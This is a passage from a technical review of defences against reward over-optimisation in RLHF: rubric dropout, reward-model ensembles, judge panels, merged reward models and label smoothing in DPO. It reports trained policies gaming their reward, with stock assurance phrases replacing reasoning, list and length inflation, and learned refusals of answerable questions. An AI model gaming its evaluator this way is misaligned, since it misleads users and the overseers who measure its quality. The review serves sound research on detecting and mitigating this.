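The answers also stayed more varied with dropout. Late in training, the full-rubric model mostly wrote repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science questions every response ran to the length limit. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 with the full rubric and 0.347 with dropout. This is some of the most direct evidence that sampling the rubric's criteria reduces formulaic writing. However, entropy doesn't measure how often phrases recur across prompts, and Yang and colleagues made only one run per condition.

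Dropout adds noise to the reward without changing which responses score higher on average. Before the scores are standardised, it multiplies a response's expected lead over the others by the share of criteria kept. The noise is greatest when the lead depends on one criterion. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept. A response that leads by 4 points on a single criterion keeps that whole lead half the time and loses it otherwise. One that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria has the same average lead, 2, but its lead is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that a model therefore learns a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than it learns to write a broadly better answer.

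This limits how much the result supports Anthropic's method. Anthropic sampled principles during labelling, and the reward model learned their average, so the policy trained against a fixed score. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is the full rubric, which the policy learned to exploit. The benefit came from changing the criteria during reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's 2022 recipe did not do.

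Overlapping criteria weaken dropout, just as overlapping principles weaken averaging. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore removed similar criteria together, which improved gold scores further at every model size and raised entropy on science questions to 0.356. Removing 60% of medical criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

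The table shows that most of the wrongly credited criteria remained under dropout. Resampling makes a judge's mistakes harder to exploit consistently, but the judge still makes them. *RubricArmor* (2026) complements this by repairing faulty criteria before reinforcement learning begins.

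## 2023 to 2026: do several reward models together resist exploitation?

Another defence against over-optimisation is to train several reward models and score every response with all of them. To exploit them, the policy has to produce responses that several models score too highly, which ought to be harder than exploiting one model. Unlike Anthropic's random draw of principles, this produces several scores for the same response, so a developer can also see how much the scores differ.

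### Five reward models and three rules

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, and added ensembles. Their gold reward was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

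Human raters disagree on at least a quarter of comparisons, so the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, including any flipped labels. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the five scores into one:

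- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalised:** the mean minus c times the variance of the scores, where c sets the price of disagreement.

The table shows the rules applied to three responses with invented scores. It uses c = 0.5, which worked best in the paper's best-of-n tests.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
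|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Answer that fools one model | 6.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −1.69 |
| Stock phrase that all five overrate | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the second response above the ordinary answer because one very high score outweighs four low ones. Both conservative rules rank it below the ordinary answer, but every rule ranks the response with the stock phrase first.

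In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two conservative rules showed no over-optimisation in either case. The plain mean did over-optimise with noisy labels, which should concern developers because real preference data is noisy.

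Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of λ = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2, which constrained the policy and reduced its gold reward a good deal. With noisy labels, the mean rule did best at λ = 0.1, ten times the penalty that suited the other rules.

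Penalising disagreement among the reward models changes which responses score well, unlike a stronger KL penalty, so the policy can move further from its starting point before its quality drops.

With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised score. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding responses that some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth model added little. The gains persisted with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were nearly as large as the policy.

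This experiment was a favorable test, though, because the flipped labels were random and so did not make all five models favor the same phrase or format. The experiment also used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality, so anything the gold model overrated counted as good.

### Twenty-five reward models and human labels

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used human labels for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in the dialogues Anthropic had collected for its April 2022 assistant. The third task was to write summaries faithful to a source document, with a reward model trained to check whether one text follows from another.

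They also made their ensembles more varied by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining, while a fine-tuning ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues used, combines five that share the same pretraining.

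The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time. The responses a model scored highest also got much lower scores from models with other pretraining runs than from models that shared its own, so models from the same pretraining run tended to make the same mistakes.

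In best-of-n sampling for summarisation, with the largest reward models and the mean rule, a still larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90% |

The pretraining ensemble removed about a third of the single model's losses, and the fine-tuning ensemble removed about a seventh. Few developers can afford five pretraining runs for one reward model, so the fine-tuning result is more relevant to most developers.

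The choice of rule mattered little here. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the worst-case rule performed less well overall. The worst-case rule can also fail because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gap between two scores, so one member's scores for a given prompt may all be ten points below the others'. That member then always supplies the minimum, and the ensemble acts as a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

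In reinforcement learning, the reward from the larger model sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models and least with pretraining ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size. But the larger model had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking. The researchers found more over-optimisation when they used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, to compare responses. A gold reward model trained on the same data as the proxies can share their errors, which makes an ensemble look safer than it is.

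### Lists in half of all answers

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up during reinforcement learning, and found five that their ensembles did not prevent:

| Task | Change during training | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers in list format rose to roughly 50% | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
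| Reddit summaries | Text shared with the post doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| Faithful summaries | Summaries became much shorter | Not applicable |
| Faithful summaries | Far fewer summaries contained numbers | Not applicable |

The lists are the closest this research comes to a measured case of boilerplate, because the policy used one format for many different prompts. Three of the five reward models in the ensemble, when used alone, raised the share of outputs formatted as lists to roughly 50%, and so did the full ensemble.

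A rough calculation suggests that the other two members did not help. It assumes that the policy started with lists in 8% of answers and that the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective applies. Going from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds of a list by 11.5. If three members had given lists the bonus needed for that increase and the other two had been neutral, the average bonus would have been three-fifths as large. The odds would have risen by a factor of 11.5^0.6, or 4.3, and lists would have reached only 27% of answers. The ensemble's policy reached about 50%, which fits the paper's conclusion that all the members scored the habit as an improvement.

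The experiment counts lists without checking whether each one suited its question, so some of the increase may have been harmless. There is less reason to think the increase reflects what raters wanted, because lists were equally common in the answers they preferred and the ones they rejected. This comparison doesn't rule out that the labels favour lists in some less visible way.

For faithful summaries, ensembles gave only small gains. The researchers suspect that when factuality is the only goal, every reward model can be exploited by the same easy strategy of writing very short summaries with no numbers, which contain little that could be wrong.

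### Agreement far from the data

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is supposed to serve as a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward such examples, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

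A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true value of adding length x to an answer is x − 0.1x², which peaks at x = 5, and the training comparisons only cover values of x up to 1. The curve is nearly straight over that range, and five reward models each fit a straight line to it, with slopes of 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10.

| Added length x | True value | Range of the five scores | Worst case | Variance-penalised, c = 0.5 |
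|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 | 9.75 |
| 20 | −20 | 18 to 22 | 18 | 19 |

The models' scores spread further apart as x grows, but every model still scores longer responses higher, so the worst-case score rises without limit. The variance-penalised score starts to fall only at x = 200, forty times the value of x at the true peak. A larger c would bring that point closer to the true peak, but the developer would need to know where the true peak was to choose c.

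This also helps explain why the two papers, which both found that ensembles beat single reward models, differ over how much over-optimisation remains. Coste and colleagues trained small reward models, often on randomly corrupted labels. Such models make many errors that vary with the seed, and conservative rules are good at catching those. Eisenstein and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind on Reddit summaries, where conservative rules slightly outperformed the mean with their smaller reward models. With larger models and human labels, a greater share of the remaining error was common to all the members.

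The two groups also measured exploitation differently. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold score, which would not reveal an excess of lists if the gold model also scored lists highly. Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the responses and counted features such as lists. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each value of λ, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked one run as it moved away from its starting point. At a given KL divergence, a policy still part-way through training may not yet have learned the most effective ways to exploit its reward.

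### What averaging converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) formalises the distinction between individual and shared errors in a theorem. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from some distribution, for instance by repeating a training run with new seeds, and averages their scores. Let r̄ be the mean reward over the whole distribution. If all the scores are bounded, then as n grows, the expected gold reward of the policy that best optimises the n-model average approaches that of the best policy for r̄, and the difference shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

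The proof has two steps. The first shows that similar rewards lead to policies of similar quality. For any two bounded rewards r and s,

difference in gold reward ≤ C × (standard deviation of the gold reward) × (distance between r and s)

where the distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two scores on the starting model's responses. The second step is the ordinary statistics of averages. The mean of n independent draws has a standard error of σ/√n, so its distance from r̄ shrinks at that rate. Five models leave about 45% of a single model's individual error, and sixteen leave 25%.

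If r̄ equals the gold reward, a large enough ensemble gives the right policy. If the models share a bias, r̄ contains that bias, and adding models brings the policy closer to the one that fully exploits it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that this explains the herding Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

The theorem may also explain why pretraining ensembles did better. Every member of a fine-tuning ensemble starts from the same pretrained model, so r̄ keeps that model's quirks however many members the developer adds. A pretraining ensemble also varies the pretraining run, which averages over those quirks. Any quirks that come from the human labels, the pretraining corpus or the architecture remain, because all 25 of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models for a given task and size shared all three.

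Strong optimisation can weaken the guarantee even in the favourable case. In the worst case, the constant C is as large as exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute score. With scores between −1 and 1, C is at most 7.4 at λ = 1 and 109 at λ = 0.5. Since the error falls only as 1/√n, keeping the same guarantee after halving λ from 1 to 0.5 would take about 220 times as many reward models. Real ensembles probably behave much better than this worst case, but the paper has no ensemble experiments to show how much better. The theorem also covers only the mean, not the conservative rules.

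Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest addressing the bias in the training data itself, by recording how strongly one response is preferred. Soft labels record this to some extent, if the judge's confidence is well calibrated.

### How many independent opinions?

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), by Afrin and Shihab (2026), measures how much of the error is shared. Write each evaluator's error as a shared part plus an individual part, and assume that the parts are independent. For n evaluators,

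variance of the mean's error = Var(shared) + Var(individual) / n

expected disagreement = Var(individual) × (n − 1) / n

The shared part does not appear in the second line, so evaluators can disagree widely even when their average is accurate, and agree closely when they are all wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove a more general version. If every evaluator overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be for a response that really was that much better. No rule that uses only the scores can tell the two cases apart, so worst-case and variance-penalised rules can't remove shared bias, however well the developer tunes them. Removing it requires some outside evidence about quality.

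If the evaluators' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. In an audit with models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that four were worth about 1.5. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a hundred evaluators would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better. The researchers had to estimate quality with another learned model, and any noise in that model looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share.

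An ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent evaluators still helps somewhat, though much of the benefit, as with softer labels, comes from delaying exploitation. If errors are normally distributed with variance v, the largest error among n sampled responses grows roughly like √(2v log n). Dividing v by 1.5 lets log n grow by a factor of 1.5 before the largest error reaches the same size, so a developer could sample about 1,000 responses instead of 100.

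Afrin and Shihab also tested six ways of using five evaluators to pick the best of 32 answers to school maths problems. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator. None of the more elaborate rules, including the worst case and a variance penalty, reliably beat the mean. However, there were only 120 problems and the generator got only 3% of its answers right, so the test could have missed a modest difference between the rules.

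### Panels of different models

Repeated training runs are likely to share errors. Models from different companies might share fewer, and a panel of them is easy to assemble now that AI judges often supply the reward directly. Rentschler and Roberts tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?", and at first the model was its own evaluator.

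Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the real answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and repeated statements of the final answer. This boilerplate replaces the reasoning with assurances that the evaluator tends to accept.

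The researchers then replaced the single evaluator with a panel of four: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward, now the average of their log-probabilities, rose more smoothly, but the same late collapse followed as the policy learned stock arguments that scored well with most of the panel.

Averaging logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.31. A single very low probability would have sharply reduced the combined score, so the collapse suggests that such low probabilities were rare.

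A small amount of outside evidence worked much better than extra evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, and declined only slightly with 1%. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that a shared error cannot be detected from scores alone. Outside evidence helps less with boilerplate in open conversation, where there is no answer key and somebody would have to decide what counts as a stock phrase.

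### Which errors spread to new prompts

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, explain why shared errors do so much damage. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5.

A grader's errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. In one test, the grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary rule with no pattern. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, so the model had learned which ones the grader would accept. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of the model's wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

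Errors about a whole category did spread. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included only twelve about such capitals that the model already answered correctly. One judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. This taught the Llama model to say "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former states' capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked that phrase, the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

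A majority vote of five judges did not help. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two trained models lost 85% and 95% of the category. The judges often made the same errors. When one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

The form of an answer spread as well, because a model can reproduce a form whatever the question is. A grader that rewarded long answers produced longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Stock phrases and list formats belong in this group. So ensembles are best at removing scattered errors about particular responses, which in reinforcement learning tend to stay with the prompts where they arose. They are worse at removing a general taste for some form of words, which affects every prompt. (Best-of-n sampling is different. It searches for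 errors afresh on each prompt, so removing scattered ones has a direct benefit.)

These experiments used short factual answers, and Yue and Vance did not establish that blind spots spread the same way in open-ended writing. Their one test with refusals was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

### Using disagreement to discard responses

Panels can still improve training when their members have different weaknesses. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using judges that scored each response against a rubric. Training on the average of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a policy that scored 0.307 on a medical benchmark, which was higher than with the weaker judge alone but lower than the 0.34 or so with the better one.

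The researchers then took the responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total, and replaced each one's score with the average for its group, so training pushed the policy neither towards nor away from it. This raised the result to 0.347. Their full method also gives more weight to the more confident judge and reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best of five single judges. On science questions, the advantage was only 0.412 to 0.406.

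The medical result probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini was both a judge in the confidence-weighted version and the benchmark's grader. Confidence weights require access to a judge's probabilities, so the researchers paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini for that version.

Discarding disagreements cannot remove a bias that both judges share, and these judges clearly shared a preference for long responses. Before training, 4% of the model's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, 43% did with GPT-4o-mini alone as the judge, and 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, an explicit penalty on length reduced this to 0.2%, and the benchmark score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. When a developer can measure a shared bias, penalising it directly is cheaper than adding judges.

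### Cheaper ensembles and merged reward models

Scoring every response several times takes a lot of computation. In *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), an ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took four times as long to train and run as a single model. To reduce the computation, some developers have an ensemble's members share one main network and give each member only its own final layer or a small set of additional weights. Others average the members' weights into a single model after training, as in the 2024 method WARM.

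Averaging weights can work because, for models that are close together, the score changes almost linearly with the weights. Let θ̄ be the average of the members' weights θᵢ. Then

r(θᵢ) ≈ r(θ̄) + slope × (θᵢ − θ̄)

The differences θᵢ − θ̄ sum to zero, so averaging both sides leaves approximately r(θ̄) on the right. The merged model's score is therefore close to the average of the members' scores. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports this in a related setting, where models that predict reward steer a language model as it writes. On one trade-off involving harmlessness, merged models gave nearly the same results as an ensemble.

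A merged model approximates the mean rule, the rule that over-optimised under label noise in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests. It produces only one score, so the developer can no longer take the lowest score or penalise disagreement between members. Members similar enough to merge usually come from the same pretrained model, so merging can replace a fine-tuning ensemble but not a more varied pretraining ensemble.

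Fu and Xue's own method builds the variety into one model. They copy some of a language model's internal layers into eight "experts", train them together on preference data, and then merge them. One expert is always active and has a fixed weight of 0.75, while a small calibration step sets the weights of the other seven. Training takes about twice as long as training an ordinary reward model, but the merged model runs just as fast.

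In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions generally kept a higher gold reward than WARM and four-model ensembles under any of the three rules. When GPT-4.1 nano was used to compare the resulting policies, most comparisons were ties. The best version won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%. A version that activated fewer experts during training won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Gold reward still fell after its peak with the merged model, though by much less than with an ordinary reward model. The gold model had also learned from the same preference data, an arrangement that hid errors in Eisenstein and colleagues' work.

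*PIRA* (2025) also uses one reward model. According to Fu and Xue, it averages that model's scores over several evaluation instructions, much like sampling principles, and over random variations in its scoring layer. They note that a single model's systematic biases can remain after this averaging.

Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles would help when developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this by combining reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters from successive rounds. Averaging their scores gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone, and averaging their weights did about as well as averaging their scores, except at intermediate KL divergences. The larger reward models benefited more from combination. By the fourth round, their mean and worst-case ensembles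 approached the results of a simpler method, which trains one reward model on the labels from every round.

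## 2023 to 2026: label smoothing put to the test

Label smoothing takes much less compute than an ensemble because it only adds one number, ε, to the loss. Most researchers who tested it after 2022 wanted to protect against labelling mistakes. Many worked with DPO, which is especially vulnerable to hard labels.

### How hard labels override the KL penalty

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) showed that near-certain preferences cancel the KL penalty, which is supposed to keep a policy near its starting point. If labellers always prefer response A to response B, the target gap is infinite, which drives B's probability to zero in the exact solution, however large λ is.

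Few real preferences are completely one-sided, but a small sample can make them look that way. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people would prefer to another 80% of the time. If the data contain two comparisons of the pair, there is a 64% chance that this response won both, and DPO then treats the preference as certain. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

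A separate reward model, which DPO lacks, gives some accidental protection. Its training stops long before any gap between scores becomes infinite, and developers often regularise it as well, so its scores understate how one-sided the labels were. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the policy close to the starting model.

Their remedy was IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. Write z for the gap between DPO's implicit scores for the preferred response w and the rejected response l:

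z = λ × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))]

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. On a pair with one hard label, DPO's loss keeps falling as z increases, while IPO's loss is lowest at z = ½. If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% at every λ.

A label of 62% also has a target gap of ½, so on a pair that appears once, IPO has the same optimum as label smoothing with ε = 0.38. This is close to Anthropic's 40–60 percent clamp. The finite target did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2024 experiments on summarising Reddit posts, where the smaller IPO models still got worse with further training.

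### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed a simpler change in 2023. Conservative DPO is label smoothing applied to the DPO loss:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary DPO. The slope of the loss is σ(z) − (1 − ε), as it is for a reward model trained with a label of 1 − ε, so the gradient reverses once the predicted preference σ(z) passes 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, that happens at a predicted preference of 90%, where the gap z is about 2.2.

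This gives λ some influence again, but the optimum can still be far from the starting model. Because z includes the factor λ, a gap of 2.2 at λ = 0.1 means the policy has changed the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Long responses can reach this through small changes to each word, such as making each word of a 200-word response about 12% more likely.

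### Why smoothing is the wrong correction for flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied how well conservative DPO works when some labels are wrong. They assumed that each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, that ε is below one half, and that the developer knows its value.

Under this assumption, smoothing is a biased correction, because its average over the random flips does not equal the DPO loss on the correct labels. An example shows why. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and chance then reverses 40% of the labels. A now wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the recorded comparisons. The flips have already softened the preference, and smoothing softens it again:

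| Loss, with ε = 0.4 | Preference the model learns | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 80% | 1.39 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 56% | 0.24 |
| Conservative DPO on flipped labels | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| Unbiased loss on flipped labels | 80% | 1.39 |

The unbiased loss in the last row is the one Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed. Write L⁺ for the DPO loss on the label as recorded and L⁻ for the loss on the opposite label. Then

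unbiased loss = [(1 − ε) L⁺ − ε L⁻] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO adds ε L⁻, whereas this loss subtracts it. If the correct label has loss L, its opposite has loss L′, and the recorded label is reversed with probability ε, then the corrected loss averages to L. When we average over correct and reversed labels, the L′ terms cancel and the coefficient of L is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

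The contrast is clearer when both losses are written in terms of z. Since L⁻ = L⁺ + z,

conservative loss = L⁺ + εz

unbiased loss = L⁺ − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] z

Smoothing penalises wide gaps, while the unbiased loss rewards them. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the model already predicts the recorded winner with 95% confidence. Ordinary DPO widens the gap with a weight of 0.05. Conservative DPO narrows it with the same weight, and the unbiased loss widens it with a weight of 0.175.

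Random flips also make data less informative. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simplified class of policies and data that cover the relevant responses well, the unbiased loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs without flips. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Film reviews and dialogue

The researchers first tested the losses on film reviews. A GPT-2 model continued the opening of a review, and a sentiment classifier, used as the gold reward, scored how positive the result was. The classifier also ranked pairs of reviews for training, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs.

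| Final gold reward | Correct labels | Flipped labels, ordinary loss | Flipped labels, smoothed | Flipped labels, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing made DPO worse and PPO better. The DPO result is somewhat noisy, since ordinary DPO dropped to 0.72 partway through training before recovering, but smoothed DPO stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. IPO did no better, at 0.82.

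The paper does not explain why smoothing helped with a separate reward model. Smoothing may have stopped the reward model from fitting individual wrong labels too closely. The smaller gaps between scores may also have mattered less, because many PPO programs rescale the scores. *Secrets of RLHF* (2024) used the same smoothed loss for its reward model and also reported an improvement on noisy data.

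The next test used Anthropic's dialogue data, to which the researchers added no flips. They measured how much training raised a policy's win rate against the preferred responses in the data:

| Policy and judge | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | Unbiased loss, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, judged by Llama 2 13B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

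Label smoothing again came last, but the comparison favours the unbiased loss because the researchers chose the best of four values of ε for that loss and used the same value for conservative DPO. They report no error bars for these win rates.

### Smoothing a reward model

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found label smoothing much more useful. Their reward model is a language model that reads two responses and predicts the letter of the better one. They first train it to write pairs of responses to prompts, which requires no preference labels, and then fine-tune it on labelled comparisons with smoothing of ε = 0.1.

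If Z(A) and Z(B) are the raw scores that the model gives to the two letters, and A is the recorded winner, the smoothed loss is

loss = −log σ(Z(A) − Z(B)) + ε (Z(A) − Z(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the gap, and it has the same form as conservative DPO. The researchers call smoothing critical to their reward models, but their ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model shows a fairly small effect:

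| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons like the training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generative model | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| The same, with GRAM's smoothing | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| GRAM without smoothing | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| GRAM with smoothing | 70.6% | 83.6% |

On RewardBench, a public set of comparisons that differ from the training data, GRAM's label smoothing added about 1.5 points and the unlabelled training stage added more than 3. Standard label smoothing helped less, raising the ordinary model from 78.8% to 79.0% and GRAM from 82.1% to 82.5%. This may be because standard smoothing spreads ε over the model's whole vocabulary, while GRAM's version moves it only between the two letters.

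With label smoothing, accuracy peaked at ε = 0.01 on comparisons like the training data and at ε = 0.1 on RewardBench. It fell on both when ε exceeded 0.1, whereas Anthropic's clamp had amounted to an ε of about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO to see how smoothing affected the responses. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with those of a reference model. The starting model won 4.6% of comparisons, a policy trained on the ordinary generative reward model won 6.8%, one trained with standard smoothing won 8.8%, and GRAM's policy won 12.6%. The order was the same after correcting for length. The researchers standardised the rewards during PPO, so smoothing cannot have helped just by shrinking all the scores.

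Smoothing does not seem to have prevented over-optimisation by itself. The researchers report that with the baseline reward models, one of which used standard smoothing, the gold score began to fall early in PPO while the learned score rose. With GRAM, both scores rose. They did not plot GRAM without smoothing, so the curves don't show how much of the benefit came from smoothing.

The paper prints a few responses but does not count repeated phrases. For one prompt, the policy trained with standard smoothing invents song lyrics that repeat the same words several times. The policies trained with two of the unsmoothed baselines repeat themselves even more obviously, one of them looping on the word "copyrighted". Song lyrics tend to be repetitive anyway, and a single prompt can't show whether smoothing affects stock phrases.

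### Random flips and a consistent taste

Randomly flipping labels pulls every preference towards 50%, but if fewer than half are flipped, the better response still wins more often than it loses. By contrast, more labels cannot correct a judge's consistent bias towards a phrase.

Suppose users don't care whether a reply contains a certain comforting phrase, but a judge picks the reply with the phrase in 75 out of 100 otherwise equal pairs. A developer assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong at random and sets ε to 0.1. The last column uses the exact solution for a phrase that starts in 2% of responses:

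| Loss | Preference the model learns | Gap | Responses with the phrase at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75% | 1.10 | 83% |
| Conservative DPO | 70% | 0.85 | 59% |
| Unbiased loss | 81% | 1.47 | 97% |
| Correct labels | 50% | 0 | 2% |

The unbiased loss corrects random label flips best, but it does worst here. It treats the 25 comparisons that the phrase lost as partly due to random flips, which strengthens the preference for the phrase. Label smoothing makes the phrase less common, but it still appears in most responses.

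The dialogue results are harder to interpret. The unbiased loss may have won more often because it corrected mistakes in Anthropic's data or because it amplified tastes that the labellers shared with GPT-4, and the win rates are not enough to tell which.

Flipping labels at random is still the usual test of robustness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (February 2026) described it as a standard protocol. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of the pairs, chosen at random. They intended this to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", but uniform flips leave out subjective judgements that lean in one direction.

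Flipping a share ε of hard labels has the same effect on the average loss as smoothing them by ε. Training on a large flipped dataset is therefore like training on a softened version of the original preferences, with some added noise. If a model still learns those preferences, a consistent preference for a stock phrase could survive label smoothing in the same way.

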